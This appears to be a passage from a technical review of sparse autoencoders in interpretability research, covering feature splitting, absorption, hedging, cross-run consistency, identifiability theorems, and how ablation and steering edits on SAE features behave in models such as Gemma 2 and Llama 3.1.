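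The toy SAE has the round-trip property for every code with one active feature. The edits still fail because setting feature 2 produces a code with two active features. The features would be fully separate only if the property held for every combination of feature values. This is impossible if the dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, because some different codes then decode to the same vector.

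Perfect reconstruction also doesn't determine what an edit will do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all the activation vectors lie along one line, infinitely many different TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. One of these SAEs might use a single feature that points along the line, while another might use two features that point 80 degrees to either side of it. The sideways parts of the two features cancel, so each must have the value 2.88 to rebuild a vector of length 1. Removing the single feature changes the vector by a length of 1, whereas removing one of the two features changes it by 2.88, mostly sideways.

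An edit like this may also take the network into states that ordinary text never produces. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that two networks could respond identically to all natural activation vectors but differently to a change in some new direction. Observing which features are active on ordinary text therefore can't establish what editing them will do.

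Encoders can also give badly wrong feature activations for vectors unlike those they were trained on. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes a feature on which ordinary activation vectors have strongly negative scores. The encoder adds a bias of about 86 to bring the total back near zero. Steering vectors made by subtracting one activation vector from another lack the negative component, so the bias alone activates the feature. An edited activation vector keeps most of its usual components and should be less of a problem, but the encoder was not trained on such vectors either.

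### Editing the code only once

One way to restore the two laws is to make all the edits in a single code and decode it only at the end. From the code (2, 0, 0), setting feature 2 to 2 and feature 1 to 0 gives (0, 2, 0) in either order. Setting feature 2 to 2 and then to 0 returns the code to (2, 0, 0). This in effect builds the SAE into the network, and the entries of the code become modular for the same reason that neurons are.

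The remaining problem is that different states of this enlarged network can correspond to the same state of the original. The codes (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2.83) differ in every feature, but both decode to (2, 2), and later layers receive only that vector. The original network's activations therefore don't determine the feature values unless we also specify an encoder.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much the choice of code matters in practice. They took pairs of sentences that a language model should continue with "is" or "are", and transferred the values of a fixed group of features from one sentence to the other. They did this once with the SAE's own codes and once with alternative codes for the same activation vectors. The alternatives used only features that were already active and reconstructed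 the vectors at least as well.

In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 304 inputs, the edit based on the SAE's own codes made the model prefer the other verb in 175 cases. The alternative edits, rescaled to the same overall length, failed to do this in 11 of those cases but succeeded in one other. When the researchers instead rescaled the alternative edits to change the model's predictions by the same amount overall, every verb choice matched. The choice of code therefore made a real but small difference. The alternatives could use only features that were already active, so the test doesn't cover disagreements as large as the one between (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2.83).

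### Carrying the error along

Another repair preserves the information that the SAE loses. The experimenter adds only the change in the edited feature to the original activation vector, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues used this method in their patching experiment, and it remains common. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies it to images, because decoding an edited code directly would mix the effect of the edit with the SAE's errors. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does the same with models that control robots. Researchers who trace causes between features also keep the errors, as additional nodes in their graphs.

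Including the reconstruction error as an extra variable completes the description of the activation vector. The toy SAE reconstructs (2, 1) as (1.5, 1.5), so replacing the vector with its reconstruction would change it even if the experimenter edited nothing. Adding back the error of (0.5, −0.5) restores (2, 1) exactly.

However, adding the error as a variable doesn't make the features separate, because editing one feature can still change another feature and the error. If we remove feature 3 from (2, 1) and keep the error, we get (0.5, −0.5). Encoding this vector changes feature 1 from 0 to 0.5 and leaves a new error of (0, −0.5). The error was zero throughout the earlier table, so keeping it would have made no difference there.

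Adding the error as a variable also makes the mismatch in dimensions worse. Bricken and colleagues' SAE would describe 512 numbers with 4,096 feature values and 512 error values, and most combinations would never occur. Because the errors have so much structure, an experimenter who holds the error fixed may also be holding part of the target concept fixed. The same problem limited the sparser dictionaries in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment.

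### Using a reversible map instead

A rotation, such as one from PCA or DAS, solves both problems. Every combination of coordinates corresponds to exactly one activation vector, so both laws hold no matter how many times the experimenter converts between the two.

A rotation, however, has only as many coordinates as the layer has dimensions. If a network stores three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a rotation can't give each its own coordinate. More complicated continuous, reversible maps have the same limit, because no continuous map can match the points of a plane one-to-one with all the points of three-dimensional space. Switching to a rotation therefore gives up the extra coordinates for concepts that made SAEs attractive.

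Reversibility also doesn't guarantee that the new variables match concepts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two concepts that are each either 0 or 1. The first new variable records whether the concepts differ, and the second copies the second concept. This loses no information, and both new variables are modular in Geiger and colleagues' sense. But setting the first variable to 0 makes the first concept equal to the second, rather than switching the first concept off. To switch it off, an experimenter would have to copy the second variable's current value into the first variable.

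Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which class of translations the researcher chooses to allow. A translation isn't acceptable just because it is reversible.

Zaghw and colleagues also considered concepts that occupy a whole block of coordinates. They proved that rewriting the coordinates within each block, and then reordering them, preserves every match between blocks and concepts. Any rewriting that mixes blocks in another way breaks at least one match. Complete blocks, rather than single coordinates, are therefore the stable units for intervention. In a small test on artificial data, the researchers transferred block edits from one autoencoder to four others with little error, after excluding six that reconstructed the data poorly. The theorem assumes that the blocks are already known and that they match the concepts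 exactly. If an SAE divides a concept among several features, the result supports editing them together, but someone must first identify which features belong together.

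## When one concept is spread over several features

A constructive causal abstraction can represent one concept with several features, because it assigns each high-level variable a group of features of any size. But the group has to contain everything that carries the variable, and no feature may belong to two groups. Suppose three features carry the language of a text, and an experimenter transfers only two of them from a French text to a German one. Later layers then receive a mixture of the two languages, so the test may fail only because the group was incomplete. If one of the three features also carries the topic, transferring all of them changes the topic too. SAE training can cause both problems. It can also produce different features on each run, so a group found in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another.

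### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that one feature in a small dictionary often becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary trained on the same layer, and called this feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features has one feature for base64 text, the one with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Of the three, one is mainly active on letters and another on digits. The third responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first. Some of these distinctions matter for the model's predictions. The digit feature gives much less support to another digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would have combined two adjacent digits into one token.

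Splitting is compatible with causal abstraction if researchers can find all the parts. The three base64 features together cover what the original one covered, and related features tend to have similar directions, which makes them easier to find. But a group of features in one dictionary doesn't correspond exactly to a group in a larger one, because features can merge as well as split.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with a spelling task. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and looked for the features that represent this letter in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. For each letter, they trained a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each probe by F1, which is close to 1 only if the probe finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. They counted a split whenever another feature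 raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L had two features, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08, while each later feature added less than 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* also describes a form of splitting that is much harder to notice, in which a specific feature absorbs part of a general one. One SAE has a feature that is active on most words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell this word and a linear probe on the activation vectors detects its first letter. A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction is about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction for S as the general feature's is, but its value is about five times as high, so it adds about as much of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

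Ablation confirmed that the model uses the S component of the feature's direction. On "short", ablating the word's own feature lowered the logit for S, relative to the average for other letters, far more than ablating any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because it makes codes sparser. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The word "short" always involves both concepts, so its activation vector is p + q, while other S words give p. An SAE can use either of two dictionaries:

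| Dictionary | Code for another S word | Code for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| p and p + q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly. Suppose 20% of inputs are other S words and 5% are "short". The average L1 penalty is then 0.30 for the first dictionary and 0.25 for the second. If every direction must have length 1, the second penalty rises to 0.27, still lower than the first. The encoder produces the second set of codes by detecting the general concept with p − q, which scores zero on "short". TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the k places for another feature.

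The general feature sometimes switches off only partly. In a toy experiment where the general concept varied in strength, its feature had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were present at full strength. The general feature can also weaken when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific concept occurred without the general one in 5% of cases, the general feature's value fell to 0.67 whenever both were present.

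Setting the "starts with S" feature to zero therefore leaves "short" unchanged, and removing the "short" feature also removes the word's first letter. The "short" feature belongs in both the group for the first letter and the group for the word's identity. Constructive abstraction does not allow a feature to be in two groups. Merging the groups would satisfy this rule, but the two concepts would no longer be separate variables.

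Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on the feature for another letter. This often worked with the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. One would expect this if other features carry the letter for some words.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Its absorption rate is the share of words, among those whose first letter the linear probe identifies correctly, on which the letter's main features are all inactive and one other feature has by far the largest ablation effect. The paper plots this rate by layer, sparsity and letter, and gives no overall figure. The rate was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries,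 and varied widely between letters. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together.

### Hedging

Smaller dictionaries have less absorption but more hedging, a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe in *Feature Hedging* (2025). If an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it may mix them in a single feature.

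The example with p and q shows why. Suppose the SAE has only one feature, and the inputs are again p in 20% of cases and p + q in 5%. A feature that points along p reconstructs the p inputs perfectly but misses q in the p + q inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. Pointing it along p + 0.24q instead reduces the error to 0.038. The SAE in the paper's experiment with these proportions learned almost this direction, with about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first. Every edit to this feature also changes the second concept, even on inputs where that concept is absent.

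If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty prevented this mixing only when the concepts had a weak positive correlation. When they were independent, the feature pointed in the right direction, but the decoder's constant term included the average amount of the missing concept.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old features contained parts of the new ones, their directions should shift as the new features take over those parts. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected by chance. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was most severe at 4,096 features and below. It decreased with size but never reached zero. One new feature responded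 to CSS style files in web pages, and the old feature that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files.

No dictionary size is likely to avoid both hedging and absorption. Hedging occurs when a dictionary with too few features is trained to minimize reconstruction error. Absorption occurs because training also favors sparsity, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows.

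### Whether two training runs find the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They found similar disagreement in three language models, and concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

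Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They pair the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, then average the absolute cosine similarity of the paired directions. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80. They also had a language model explain each feature in a sample of pairs and rate how similar the paired explanations were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, scored 8.3 out of 10 on average, while the least similar pairs scored 1.7.

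Features that were active more often were also more consistent:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The same pair of dictionaries could have an average similarity of 0.80 and share 30% of their features. But the two papers' results conflict on which designs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. This might be because Song and colleagues chose the settings that made each design most consistent, or because they used a much smaller language model and dictionary.

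Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data suggest that dictionary size matters a great deal, though nobody knows the right size for a language model. When the data had 80 true directions and the SAEs had 160 features, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from other runs. With spare features, several learned directions can match one true direction about equally well, and different runs settle on different ones. When the data had 800 true directions and the SAEs had only 80 features, the similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

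### When the true features are recoverable

Song and colleagues explain the consistency of TopK SAEs with a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different codes with at most k active features decode to the same vector. If two such dictionaries exactly reconstruct the vectors produced by a suitable set of these codes, they must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their features.

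The toy dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2.83) decode to the same vector. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) states a similar condition in terms of the spark, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent directions. If the spark of the true directions is greater than 2k, and at most k concepts are present at once, the original concept values are the unique sparsest solution. The toy dictionary has a spark of 3, so this guarantee covers only k = 1. The same limit applies to any dictionary in which one direction is the sum of two others, for example when the "comma" direction equals "punctuation mark" plus "this particular mark".

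The theorem that Song and colleagues use also needs data with enough different combinations of features. It describes a set of codes whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800 codes. With 16,384 features and k = 32, it is about 10²⁰⁰, far more than anyone could collect. Smaller samples may be enough in practice. With 50,000 samples, TopK SAEs in the paper recovered 16 artificial directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

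More samples wouldn't help if some combinations never occur. The absorption example satisfies the condition on decoding, and both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, yet they differ by more than order and scaling. The theorem doesn't apply because "short" never appears without "starts with S". Zhao also notes that if two concepts always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activation vectors can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

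*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two trained SAEs nearly agree in both their dictionaries and their codes, even with small reconstruction errors. One condition is that each SAE gives its active features the values that best reconstruct the input. But agreement between SAEs doesn't show that they are right. Every training run might absorb "starts with S" into "short" in the same way, since this lowers the loss.

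*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against the stronger hope that SAEs would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. A technique called stitching shows that dictionaries are incomplete. Training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first shows that many features are combinations of features from a smaller SAE. In the earlier work that introduced this second technique, a feature for "Einstein" breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for canonical units with other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

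Song and colleagues reply that consistent features are useful even if they aren't canonical, because researchers can reuse interpretations from one run to the next. Causal abstraction doesn't require features to be indivisible. A high-level model may have a variable for whether the text is about Einstein and ignore its parts. The parts become a problem when the model also has a variable for "physicist", because the two variables would then share a feature or depend on overlapping directions.

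### Blocks as the units

One response is to treat groups of features, or blocks, as the units, and not to expect single features within a block to have a stable meaning. This is supported by Zaghw and colleagues' theorem that reversible changes within blocks, followed by reordering, preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, while any other reversible change breaks at least one. Two representations could therefore divide a concept differently among a block's features, and an intervention on the whole block would still have the same meaning in both.

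Their example with two concepts, x₁ and x₂, shows what mixing blocks does. The new variables are y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if the concepts differ, and y₂ = x₂. The table shows every case in which an experimenter sets x₁ to 0:

| x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂ after the edit | y₁, y₂ after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
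| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

After the edit, y₁ always matches y₂, so no fixed setting of y₁ has the same effect. The new variables also break the rule about separate groups, because reading x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂, and reading x₂ also requires y₂. The two models still agree if the experimenter translates each edit correctly.

To prove that no larger class of rewritings is safe, the paper uses the most detailed high-level model possible, whose variables hold the complete contents of the blocks. This abstraction still holds after a rewriting only if each original block can be computed from a single new group. That is possible only if the rewriting didn't mix the blocks.

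A less detailed abstraction can still fit when a rewriting mixes variables from different blocks. Suppose four variables are each 0 or 1, with x₁ and x₂ in one block and x₃ and x₄ in another, and the high-level model records only whether the two variables in each block differ. A rewriting that flips both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether x₁ and x₂ differ, so the high-level model still fits.

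In the paper's test of transferring edits, each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates and learned to reconstruct ten-dimensional artificial data. The data depended on two concepts and on two other quantities that were not part of the high-level model. The researchers edited a block in a reference autoencoder to change one concept, then translated the edit for four other autoencoders with a map fitted between matching blocks. They compared each result with the data that the true formula gives when only that concept changes.

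The error was at most 0.012, on a scale where always guessing the average would score 1. Reconstruction alone gave errors of 0.007 to 0.008, so the edits and their translation added little. The six autoencoders the researchers excluded had reconstruction errors of about 0.1. The test was also favorable in other ways, because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the formula that generated the data, and the researchers used the known concept values to match blocks to concepts.

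The theorem assumes that the blocks are known and match concepts exactly, which SAEs don't provide. Splitting fits the theorem best, because the features that a concept splits into could form a block. Absorption doesn't fit, because the "short" feature would have to be in two blocks. The theorem also covers only edits that set whole blocks to fixed values. Finally, it compares representations related by an invertible map, and two SAEs with more features than dimensions generally aren't related in this way.

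### What newer designs improve

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first, general features to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. If the "starts with S" feature switched off on "short", the reconstruction that uses only the general features would get worse. Karvonen and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30 to 40% on absorption and on removing an unwanted concept from a classifier. The second test starts with a classifier that has learned, say, gender along with profession, and checks whether ablating a few features removes gender's influence. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Their advantage in removing unwanted concepts disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the concepts less clearly.

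This improvement comes with more hedging, because the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect small dictionaries. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 in the loss produced nearly perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 features, and gave each about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger level. This did better than both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on three of the measures they tested, and kept absorption low. But a weight that cancels the two effects for one concept may not do so for another. The Matryoshka loss also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation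 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Block-sparse featurizers, introduced in June 2026, learn groups of directions instead of single ones. Zaghw and colleagues report that the visual concepts these methods recover typically have two to four dimensions, and that the coordinates within each block are determined only up to a rotation. The theorem allows such rotations, so they don't affect interventions on whole blocks. These methods supply candidates for the blocks that the theorem assumes, though someone still has to test which concept each block carries. They may also be open to absorption, since favoring fewer blocks can lead a method to represent "short" with one block instead of two.

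## What happens when a single feature is changed

Most experiments still edit one feature at a time, even though a concept may be spread over several. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation vector x as a code f.
2. Replace one entry of the code, fⱼ, with a new value v, and leave the other entries alone.
3. Decode the edited code.
4. Put the result in place of x, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of a run without the edit.

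Because the decoder only adds up directions, steps 2 and 3 amount to adding (v − fⱼ)dⱼ to the reconstruction, where dⱼ is the feature's direction. The common edits differ only in the choice of v. Suppose a feature has the value 3 at one position in a text and 0 at another, and averages 0.2 over many texts:

| Edit | New value v | Multiple of dⱼ added where the feature is 3 | Multiple added where it is 0 |
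|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Mean-ablation | 0.2 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Clamping to 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Steering by 10 | fⱼ + 10 | 10 | 10 |

Zero-ablation affects only the positions where the feature is active. Mean-ablation preserves the feature's average contribution, but adds a little of it where it would normally be absent. Clamping and steering can both raise a feature far above its usual values. Of the two, only clamping sets the feature to a chosen value, as an intervention algebra requires.

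### The baseline

In step 4, comparing the edited output with the original output would count reconstruction error as part of the feature's effect. The toy dictionary from earlier encodes (2, 1) as 2.12 units of its diagonal feature and reconstructs it as (1.5, 1.5). Suppose the rest of the network outputs the first coordinate, which is normally 2. Setting the feature to zero and decoding gives (0, 0), so the output falls from 2 to 0. But replacing the vector with its unedited reconstruction already lowers the output to 1.5, so the feature accounts for 1.5 of the drop and reconstruction error for the other 0.5.

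There are two ways to avoid this mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so that the two runs differ only in the feature. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) keeps the reconstruction error, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and compares the edited run with the normal run. In the example, the second method gives (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls from 2 to 0.5, again a drop of 1.5.

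The two methods make the same change from different starting points, so their effects on the output can differ if the later layers are nonlinear. If the network instead outputs the ReLU of the second coordinate, removing the feature lowers the output from 1.5 to 0 with the first method and from 1 to 0 with the second. Keeping the error leaves the model closer to its normal state but, as mentioned earlier, may leave part of the concept in place.

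### Does removing a feature do anything?

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest kind of feature, one that is active almost only on a single word and its variants. For their causal tests, they found such features by comparing decoder directions with the language model's input token embeddings. They zero-ablated each feature wherever it was active, left the reconstruction error in place, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own token. As controls, they ablated other features from the same SAE with similar average values.

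The tests covered 208 layers, every layer with an available SAE in seven combinations of language model and SAE type. In 178 of them, ablating single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls, after correcting for the number of tests. The effects were often small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces a token's odds by about 23%. Across models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, but only 13% of features for content nouns.

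"Necessary" is therefore a strong word for what the tests found. The measure is also somewhat indirect. At a position where the text contains "cat", the logit for "cat" reflects how likely the model is to predict the same word *next*. A feature could be essential for understanding the word without affecting that logit much.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token's rank stayed within a factor of two of its old value when they read predictions directly from the edited layer. It did for 96 to 98% of features in the LlamaScope SAEs, which suggests that other features carry the same information. The figure was 62 to 71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2, but 91% on Gemma 3 1B. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained. However, it tested LlamaScope SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma models, so the language models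 could be responsible instead. Comparisons within the Gemma models are more informative. For 627 matched tokens, ablating BatchTopK features did more damage than ablating Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. But in a smaller test that changed only the activation rule, JumpReLU features mattered more than TopK ones, so something else about the training must also affect how much a single feature matters.

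A feature can also have no effect because it is never active when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that represents 22 concepts well in eight dimensions. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the network's activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. Bal then matched each concept to the feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were never active when their concept appeared alone, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the good SAE.

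The abstract describes the 77% as features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.9, but only about 11% of the matches in SAEs with k = 13 passed it. A later rerun with fixed numerical settings counted only matches above the threshold. In that rerun, 3 of 18 features (17%) were inactive in the poor SAE, and again 2 of 22 in the good one.

The two failures in the good SAE occur because the toy network stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. Since feature values can't be negative, the feature is active for one concept and inactive for the other, although its direction matches both almost perfectly apart from sign. Ablating the feature has no effect on the second concept, but adding a negative multiple of its direction produces that concept quite specifically. A feature can therefore be used to steer the network toward a concept it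 doesn't detect.

It is unclear how common this is in language models. Bal also tested one SAE on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by a short set of example prompts. Only 7 had a matching feature even at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those 7 features was never active. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. With so few matches, the result mainly shows that the problem can occur outside toy networks.

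### Predicting an edit from correlations or gradients

A large SAE has too many features to rerun the model for each one, so researchers have to choose which to test. They usually rank features by how closely their activity follows some behavior, using correlations, differences between averages, or the weights of a linear probe. They can instead use the model's gradient to estimate the effect of changing each feature.

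Let F(x) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast F changes as each entry of x changes. For a small edit Δ,

F(x + Δ) − F(x) ≈ Δ · ∇F(x)

Zero-ablation changes the activation by Δ = −fⱼdⱼ, so its estimated effect is −fⱼ(dⱼ · ∇F(x)), summed over the positions in the text. If a feature has the value 3 and one unit of its direction raises F by 0.1, removing it should lower F by about 0.3. One backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, and each feature's estimate then takes only an inner product. Researchers call this method attribution patching and also use it to build causal graphs of features.

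*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, by Guo, Li and Chen, compares the two approaches and includes an example of how correlation can fail. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector are always equal, and the output is the second one. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, so a regression implies that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But changing the first coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The gradient gives the right answer, because the output's derivative with respect to the first coordinate is zero.

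Two networks can behave identically on all ordinary text and still respond differently to an edit. Guo and colleagues prove this by adding to a network's output a linear term that is zero on every activation vector in the data but nonzero along some direction in which those vectors never vary. Every correlation and every probe stays the same, but the response to an edit along that direction can be any number. Observations therefore can't determine the size or sign of an edit's effect unless the edit stays within the variation already observed. In their own evaluation, they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary in at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Researchers can still determine the effect, because they have the network's weights and can compute the gradient.

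The experiments used one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included naming capitals, repeating patterns and simple arithmetic. Guo and colleagues selected features with 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. For each feature, they computed the gradient estimate and the change implied by a linear probe on the feature's score at the last position. They then ablated the feature and checked which of the two predictions had the right sign.

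| Model | Gradient estimate has the right sign | Probe-implied change has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect when the probe implied almost none. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last position, which is the only position the probe uses, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages correlational methods. But probes that averaged over all positions still overstated the effects, and the original probes overstated them greatly. For steering, the gradient estimate was typically 3 to 5% as large as the change the probe implied.

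Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

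The gradient was also better at choosing features. In 28 sets of candidates, it identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with 3 times for the correlational method and once for the probe. Each edit in this test was as large as the feature's highest observed value. At that size, the gradient estimate almost always had the right sign, but at five times that size, it was off by more than half the estimate for most features. Steering experiments often use edits this large. Gradients are therefore useful for finding candidates and predicting ablations, but the effects of strong steering have to be tested directly.

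### Why features steered badly in AxBench

Steering was supposed to be one of the main uses of SAE features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with simpler methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took concepts from the automatically written labels of SAE features, 500 at each of four layers. For each concept, they steered the model while it responded to ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the best steering strength and five for the test. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

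SAE features averaged 0.165. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, scored 0.615. Even difference-in-means scored 0.239. It just subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, so they chose the feature that best separated labeled examples of each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, measured as the chance that the feature ranked a text with the concept above one without it. But the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that is better at detecting a concept is not necessarily better at producing it.

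Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which reflect patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which influence what it writes. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature really promotes those tokens. The model runs on the neutral phrase "In my experience," while the feature is raised by ten times the largest value in the code. If the highest-ranked token on the list then has rank r out of V tokens and probability p, the score is

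(1 − r/V) · p

minus the same quantity before the edit.

A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Weak steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces fluent sentences about hair. In samples of 100 features per layer, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features scored high on both.

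Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
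| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

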